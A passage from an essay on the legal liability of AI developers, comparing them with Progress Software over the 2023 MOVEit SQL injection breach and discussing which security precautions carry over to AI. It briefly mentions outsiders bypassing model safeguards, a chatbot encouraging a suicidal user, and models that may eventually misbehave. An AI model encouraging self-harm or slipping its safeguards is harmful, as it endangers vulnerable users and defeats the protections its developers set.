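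The comparison works better when an outsider steals a model or bypasses its safeguards, since that person, like a hacker, looks for weaknesses and adapts to defences. Even then, the AI developer is often more like the company that made the faulty software than the customers attacked through it. In 2023 criminals stole data from more than 2,000 organizations through a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program made by Progress Software. Nobody had reported the flaw, so customers had no fix to install, but it was an SQL injection flaw, a type Progress could have tested for. In July 2025 a federal judge let much of the resulting litigation continue.

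AI developers have a better defence than hacked companies in one respect. Security has decades of agreed precautions, so a court can check whether a company installed a fix or encrypted its files. Developers have no equally settled list for preventing a chatbot from encouraging a suicidal user, and one could take every precaution known at the time and still fail. Some security advice does apply to AI, since a developer who believes that every model will eventually misbehave can restrict what its agents can do, just as a network designer limits what an intruder can reach.
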